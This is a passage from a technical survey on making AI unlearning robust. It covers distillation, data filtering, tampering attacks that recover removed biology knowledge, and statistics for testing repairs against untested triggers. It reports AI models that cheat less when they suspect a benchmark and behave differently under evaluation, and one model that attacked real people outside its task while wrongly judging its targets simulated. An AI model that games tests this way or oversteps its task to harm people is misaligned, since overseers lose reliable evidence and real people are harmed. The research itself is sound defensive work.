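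These results fit Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, and suggest that other ways of choosing layers can work better. The method takes little computing power but a lot of analysis. The classifiers worked because there were only three sports to tell apart. For CounterFact, where the answers can be almost anything, Guo and colleagues had to trace which MLPs fed the components that produce the answer.

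*TULIP* (2026) chooses which layers to change separately for each input, picking those where the unwanted answer first becomes readable. On TOFU's reworded questions, its Forget Quality held up, while the scores of NPO and SimNPO fell sharply. The forgetting also survived rounding to 8 bits per weight but weakened at 4 bits, perhaps because TULIP's update acts along a single direction. *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, the 2026 paper on knowledge left in internal states, introduces PARS, a method that also targets those states. It was compared with sharpness-aware minimization, a method designed to resist relearning. After relearning on forgotten news articles, word-for-word recall was 61% lower with PARS, but recall of the articles' content was only 19% lower. Minor Component Unlearning has a similar aim but selects directions in the activations instead of layers.

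### Copying the behavior into fresh weights

All these repairs keep weights that once held the unwanted material, whereas Lee and colleagues discard them. In their Korean experiment, only the student that started from random weights relearned as slowly as the clean oracle. A developer with a real model has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues asked whether an ordinary unlearned model could serve as the teacher.

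The developer first suppresses the unwanted capability with a standard unlearning method. The developer then trains a new model of the same design (the student), starting from random weights, to match the suppressed model's (the teacher's) output probabilities on ordinary pretraining text, which is called *distillation*. If the suppressed capability is Korean, the student still learns English because the teacher predicts English well. But the teacher's outputs on Korean text contain little useful information, and any Korean left in its weights can reach the student only through those outputs.

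Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods. In each case the student was considerably harder to retrain than its teacher, and some students came close to a model trained without the unwanted data. The student's quality depended on the teacher's. On arithmetic, the teacher unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, which it was supposed to lose. A method that pushes the model toward equal probabilities for all tokens produced a teacher with 80% and 1.3% accuracy on the same tasks, and a better student.

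Training a student from scratch costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the suppressed model instead of replacing it. If $\theta_s$ stands for the suppressed model's weights and $N$ for random weights, the student starts from

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_s + \alpha\beta N.$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20 and gains a random amount scaled by 0.06. Distillation from the undamaged teacher then repairs the student. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of what remained hidden in the teacher's weights, but the student takes longer to repair.

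They measured the benefit as

$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where $P$ is performance on the unwanted skill after relearning. A value of 0 means no improvement over plain unlearning, and 1 means the student resists relearning as well as a model trained without the unwanted data. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with computing cost, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, clear gains began at about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60% to 80% of the computing power needed to retrain from scratch. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires someone to classify all of it.

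Those models had only 100 to 300 million weights. The results were weaker when the researchers tried to remove WMDP's biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model with about 2 billion weights. UNDO again slowed relearning, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 points on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. With more damage, the model did not recover enough of its general ability. Its MMLU score recovered only to 37% with $\alpha = 0.35$, compared with 55% for the original model, and stayed at the guessing rate of 25% with $\alpha = 0.6$.

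Lee and colleagues blame insufficient training. They distilled Gemma on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount used in its pretraining. The small models at $\alpha = 0.6$ had needed 20% to 35% of their pretraining amount. Their explanation is plausible, and a large developer could afford to test it, but nobody has shown that the small-model results hold at that scale. The method is most attractive to developers who already plan to distill a large model into a cheaper one, since unlearning beforehand adds little cost.

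The WMDP experiment also exposed a problem that could affect any repair built on contrasting data. Lee and colleagues had difficulty unlearning with the benchmark's own texts combined with ordinary articles. They suspected that the forget and retain texts differed in so many incidental ways that a model could use those differences, rather than the subject, to reach a low training loss without losing the knowledge. They had another model turn both sets into questions and answers of the same form, which left the subject as the main difference.

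"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" tested distillation only for removing capabilities. Distillation might also remove a backdoor, because a student that never sees the trigger during distillation has no triggered outputs to copy. That argument is weaker for UNDO, whose student keeps part of the old weights.

### A model that never learned the material

Training-data filtering leaves material out before pretraining, so applying it to an existing model means retraining from scratch rather than repairing the model. It is useful as a benchmark because it shows how a model behaves when the knowledge is really absent.

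O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such models with 6.9 billion weights. They had a language model list key terms from WMDP's biology texts, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. A strong filter removed every match, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A weaker filter sent some of the matches to a small classifier and kept those labeled harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

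The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the biology texts for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this better than models protected by *circuit breaking*, which trains low-rank patches to scramble a model's activations on harmful text. They estimated that filtering was more than ten times as resistant as existing safeguards added after pretraining.

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology soon undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The circuit-broken model didn't learn the answers from that text, so it must have kept them after circuit breaking.

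A model can score 46% on the full set of WMDP biology questions without using any knowledge of biology, by always choosing the longest answer. The 25% expected from guessing is therefore too low a baseline for these questions. To address this, O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that models could answer from the options alone, and also scored each answer without showing the other options.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, and they answered questions well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods protect against different things. No combination of the two methods withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

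The size of filtering's advantage depends on how finely the data is filtered and what filtering is compared with. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measured how much fine-tuning a model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as one unlearned with RMU, a much smaller gap than in *Deep Ignorance*. A model trained on data with individual tokens removed needed 13 times as many as the RMU model. Filtering's advantage over RMU also grew with model size, which is a bad sign for using RMU on large models.

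*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) says filtering takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning to undo, but those ratios don't support a claim that strong. It also cites the genome model Evo 2, which improved in some of its capabilities after fine-tuning on viral genomes left out of its training data. Without an unfiltered version as a baseline, nobody can say how much of the lost ability came back.

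Other researchers prepare for removal during pretraining. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes SGTM, a method that concentrates the unwanted knowledge in particular weights so that developers can remove it later. Undoing the removal took as many retraining steps as undoing strict filtering. When the researchers matched the models on general knowledge, SGTM did about as well as a weak filter and better than the strict filter only in the first 100 steps or so. *DETER* examines whether the material that a filter would discard can instead make a model harder to fine-tune on that subject. Like PEARL, it aims to make the model more resistant than a lack of knowledge alone would.

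Filtering works much less well for dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works better when a behavior requires precise information. Describing a laboratory technique takes details that appear in relatively few documents, whereas insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request does not. If they are right, filtering pretraining data won't produce a clean comparison model for faults like emergent misalignment, and researchers will have to use a copy saved before the bad fine-tuning.

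## How can a repair be tested against triggers nobody has listed?

A developer can only test a repair on prompts that someone wrote or generated. Suppose a repaired model answers 300 hinted questions and never follows the hint. How the developer chose the questions matters more than their number in judging whether the model would also ignore a kind of hint that nobody has thought of.

### What a clean run of 300 prompts proves

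If the true failure rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent draws from one source, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 300$, the bound is about 1%. It holds only for prompts drawn the same way, and only if, given the overall rate, the result on one prompt doesn't help predict the result on another.

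Trigger families violate the second condition. Suppose the 300 prompts come from four families, 75 from each, and a repair either works on a whole family or fails on all of it. After the first prompt from a family, the other 74 add no information. The developer then has only four observations from which to predict whether the repair works on a fifth family, and the repair could still fail on up to 53% of families.

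| Independent observations, all clean | Highest failure share still possible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

All-or-nothing families are an extreme case, but the backdoors that Bouger and colleagues planted in Llama-3.1-8B came close to it. For faults that behave less sharply, survey statisticians use an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

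where $m$ is the number of prompts per family and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a family are. With $\rho = 0$ the 300 prompts count as 300, and with $\rho = 1$ they count as 4. Even $\rho = 0.1$ reduces them to about 36, which raises the bound to roughly 8%. A run without failures gives no estimate of $\rho$, so the developer has to take one from a weaker repair that still fails sometimes, or assume the worst.

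Repeated sampling needs the same correction. The earlier bound of about 0.4% came from 800 clean attempts, 100 on each of eight questions, and applies only to those questions. For predicting behavior on new questions, each tested question counts as one observation, so there are only eight. The model could still misbehave on up to 31% of new questions often enough for 100 attempts to reveal it.

Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume that the developer drew the families at random from all those users will produce. Nobody has a list of those families, so developers test the ones that occur to them, which are likely to be the ones they had in mind when they built the repair, and an attacker will look for a family that fails.

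### Holding out whole families

A random split of the prompts puts every family into both the repair data and the test, so it measures only how well the repair works in new contexts. To test the repair on new families, the developer can build it from three families, test it on the fourth, and rotate until each has been the test family once. The four results should be reported separately. If the model followed 3%, 4% and 5% of the hints in three held-out families and 48% in the last (invented figures), the average of 15% would hide the high rate in the last family.

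Rotation tests four different repairs, each built from less data than the final one. It therefore measures how well the repair method carries over, and the finished repair may carry over somewhat better. Rotation also leaves no unused family for testing the finished repair, unless the developer sets one aside at the start and never uses it to choose settings.

For a fixed number of prompts, adding families usually helps more than adding prompts per family. If a repair fails on 30% of all families, a test on four randomly chosen families will miss this 24% of the time, but a test on ten will miss it only 3% of the time. If no failures appear, spreading 300 prompts over 15 families instead of four lowers the 95% upper bound on the share of bad families from 53% to 18%. However, 20 prompts per family can miss a weak effect, since a family with a 5% failure rate would show no failures about a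 third of the time.

### Altering the weights as a stand-in for unseen prompts

Writing 15 distinct families of triggers is hard, so a test that needs no list of triggers would be valuable. Retraining the model is one candidate, if the behavior's return under retraining helps predict whether prompts can bring it back.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared the two across 65 models. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove WMDP's biology knowledge, saved eight checkpoints from each, and added one publicly released model. They ran 11 attacks on every model and measured how much each attack raised accuracy on the biology questions.

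Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Four used automated searches for text that would bring back the knowledge, and the fifth was a handwritten introduction claiming that experts had verified the answers. Each of these attacks had to add the same text to every question, so the text couldn't supply individual answers. The other six were *model tampering* attacks, which alter activations or weights. Two perturbed the token vectors or the activations at layer 5, one deleted 15% of the weights, one fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers, with LoRA or with all the weights.

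Che and colleagues report that models vulnerable to milder forms of tampering (perturbed vectors, perturbed activations, deleted weights and Wikipedia training) also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers instead gave an upper bound on what the prompt attacks recovered for 64 of the 65 models. On those models, the better of the two biology attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks.

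They call the estimate conservative because of that ceiling, since it errs toward rating a model as more vulnerable than known prompts can show. The table gives percent accuracy on the biology questions for five of the methods, using the best checkpoint from each, and shows how far the ceiling can be above what known prompts achieve. ELM trains a model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject, and TAR trains it to withstand later fine-tuning.

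| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Prompts raised the circuit-broken model's accuracy by 2 points, and tampering raised it by 40. The gains for the RMU model were 8 and 31 points, so it was more vulnerable to prompts but less vulnerable to tampering. A developer who ranked repairs by how well they survive aggressive retraining could therefore rank them wrongly for users who can only send prompts. TAR is the only method that kept accuracy low even under the most effective attack, but its models often had difficulty writing fluently.

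The 65 models also provide weaker evidence for prediction than their number suggests, because nearly all are checkpoints from eight training runs. Che and colleagues don't treat their p-values as formal tests because the models aren't independent. But in one analysis, they fitted a regression to predict the success of the strongest prompt attack on each model, leaving out all models from one unlearning method at a time. With four predictors, adding tampering results to prompt results improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

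They also call this modest gain conservative because the prompt attacks they held out closely resemble the ones they kept (the two strongest had a correlation of 0.88), so known prompts predict them unusually well. A new attack might resemble the known ones less, in which case tampering could improve the prediction more. This argument is reasonable but untested. Tampering didn't consistently help when the target was average success instead of the worst case.

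The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, provided a better test by running its own attack, which the team members who built the defenses could not see. The correlations were weaker for this secret attack, but deleting weights and training on Wikipedia still predicted its results. Biology fine-tuning matched or beat the secret attack on 60 of 65 models, so it set too low a ceiling for the other five.

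It failed more broadly in a smaller experiment on refusals. Che and colleagues attacked nine versions of the same Llama model, eight of which were meant to refuse harmful requests. The success rate of tampering correlated with that of Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs, but usually wasn't higher.

There is no mathematical guarantee that a repair that survives a search over token vectors, or retraining, will also hold against unlisted triggers. Every prompt is a sequence of token vectors, so an unlimited search over such vectors would cover all prompts of a given length. But Che and colleagues capped the size of their perturbations, and no real search is exhaustive. Even this theoretical argument doesn't apply to retraining.

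The choice of questions also matters. WMDP scores left some differences in scores on AISI's separate biology test unexplained, and tampering success on WMDP was only weakly related to those differences, except when the tampering involved deleting weights or training on Wikipedia. Che and colleagues conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks but not necessarily about new tasks. An untested trigger could resemble either, since a reworded hint is close to a new attack on the same task, while a coding template that brings out misaligned answers about politics is closer to a new task. The study included no backdoors, so it did not directly test planted triggers.

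Tampering at least takes little compute. A single training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, whereas the automated prompt searches needed hundreds or thousands of passes through the model.

### Measuring how much the repair changed

A developer might also hope to judge a repair from the size of the change inside the model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, propose a measure called Concept Fisher, or CoFi. For each weight $\theta_i$ it averages the squared gradient of the model's prediction error $L$ over a set of texts $C$:

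$$\hat F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2.$$

A large value means that a small change to this weight would noticeably affect predictions on those texts. The CoFi shift compares the whole list of values before and after unlearning:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CoFi}(C) = \frac{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta) - \hat F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta)\rVert}.$$

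If a model had only two weights, and unlearning changed them from 3 and 4 to 3 and 1, the shift would be 3/5, or 60%.

TRIAGE computes the shift on the forget set, on related material the model should keep, and on general text. For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP, the shifts were 7.05%, 6.04% and 0.24%. Refusal training with DPO produced a much larger shift on the related material (17.82%) than on the forget set (7.60%), although accuracy on related questions fell by only 6.6%. An accuracy test alone would not have revealed this, but it isn't clear that the shift did any harm.

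Ataee and Triantafillou then retrained 11 of the unlearned models. The CoFi shift on the forget set had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy that retraining recovered. Models with a larger shift tended to recover more, which is the opposite of what a developer would hope for. Retraining raised accuracy on the forgotten material by 27 points for RMU and by 30 for a variant, Adaptive-RMU.

Much of the correlation may come from models on which unlearning had almost no effect. Three of the 11 had shifts of 0.08% or less and had barely lost any accuracy, so they had little to recover. Three others recovered almost nothing because unlearning had badly damaged them, as their large shifts on general text show. Without these three, the rank correlation was 0.68, but with only eight models left it was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. The figures don't show whether CoFi can be used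 to distinguish lasting repairs from fragile ones among repairs that work.

Ataee and Triantafillou therefore warn that a large shift doesn't prove removal, because suppression or rerouting could also cause one. The measure still requires a list, since it depends on the texts used to compute it, and they acknowledge that it may miss effects that appear only under other styles of prompt. The activation distance of Bouger and colleagues has a similar limit, because computing it requires the second trigger.

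### When the model suspects a test

All the bounds above assume that the model behaves the same on test prompts as on any others. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of test cases.

If the same share applied to a repair test with 300 clean results, only 12 would come from prompts on which the model had not raised the possibility of a test. If suspicion changes behavior, only those 12 show how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, and they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. The trigger would in effect be the absence of any sign of a test, and few test prompts lack such signs.

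That is the worst case, because a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. The direct evidence on behavior is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results come from one environment, and peralice calls the work tentative.

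Anthropic also inhibited a model's internal vector associated with being tested, and misaligned behavior increased moderately, according to a system card passage reproduced on a forum page of Ivanov's. Random control vectors had much smaller effects, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the increase.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in similar real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective and telling it an incorrect one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. A model's belief about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than whether it suspects a test, and a wrong guess can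 make a repair look worse than it is.

So a developer can't subtract a fixed amount from a clean score. Even for Mythos 5.2, the size of the correction is unknown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but argues that the company said little about how this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

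If a repaired model recognizes a test and fails it, the failure still counts, but a pass doesn't show how the model will behave in real use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its assigned task. In replications, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model thinks the setting is simulated.

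### An order for the tests

The tests below start with those that can quickly reject a bad repair. The order matters because some tests make others easier to interpret, and some take little enough effort to run first. Each test requires the failure rate from before the repair and, where one exists, a clean copy of the model that has had the same repair training.

1. Test the known trigger in new wordings and contexts, and score complete answers. A clean run on 300 independent prompts rules out a failure rate above about 1% on prompts of that kind. If the fault appears often, the later tests are unnecessary.

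2. Test families that played no part in building or tuning the repair, including cues copied from the data that caused the fault, if the developer knows what it was. Fifteen clean families rule out a bad share above 18% among families chosen the same way. A single family with a high failure rate rules out the claim that the repair carries over to new families in general.

3. Check general ability and fluency. This rules out the possibility that the fault disappeared, or failed to return, only because the model can no longer do much of anything.

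4. Round the weights to the precision that users will receive, delete a small share of them, and separately fine-tune the model on unrelated text. None of these supplies examples of the fault. If it returns in the repaired model but doesn't appear in the clean copy, the repair was suppression. If it stays away, the test has ruled out the most fragile kinds of block, and the results of Che and colleagues give some reason to expect more resistance to unseen prompts.

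5. Retrain the repaired model and the clean copy on examples of the fault, at several learning rates and for long enough to see both rates rise. For independent facts, retrain on some and test the others. Similar curves rule out a large hidden remainder that this kind of training can reach. A faster return in the repaired model shows suppression.

6. Repeat the first two tests inside anonymized real conversations, then with a line that states what the test measures. If the failure rate falls when the line is present, the model can adjust its behavior to the objective, and a clean score without the line may partly reflect a correct guess. If nothing changes, the test has ruled out a strong effect of that particular line, but the model may have guessed the objective already.

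7. Monitor the model after release and turn each new failure into a family for the second test. This can't rule out anything in advance, but it is the only test in which users, and not the developer, choose the prompts. OpenAI reports that when it built evaluations from failures it had observed in real use, improvements on them led to safer behavior in production.
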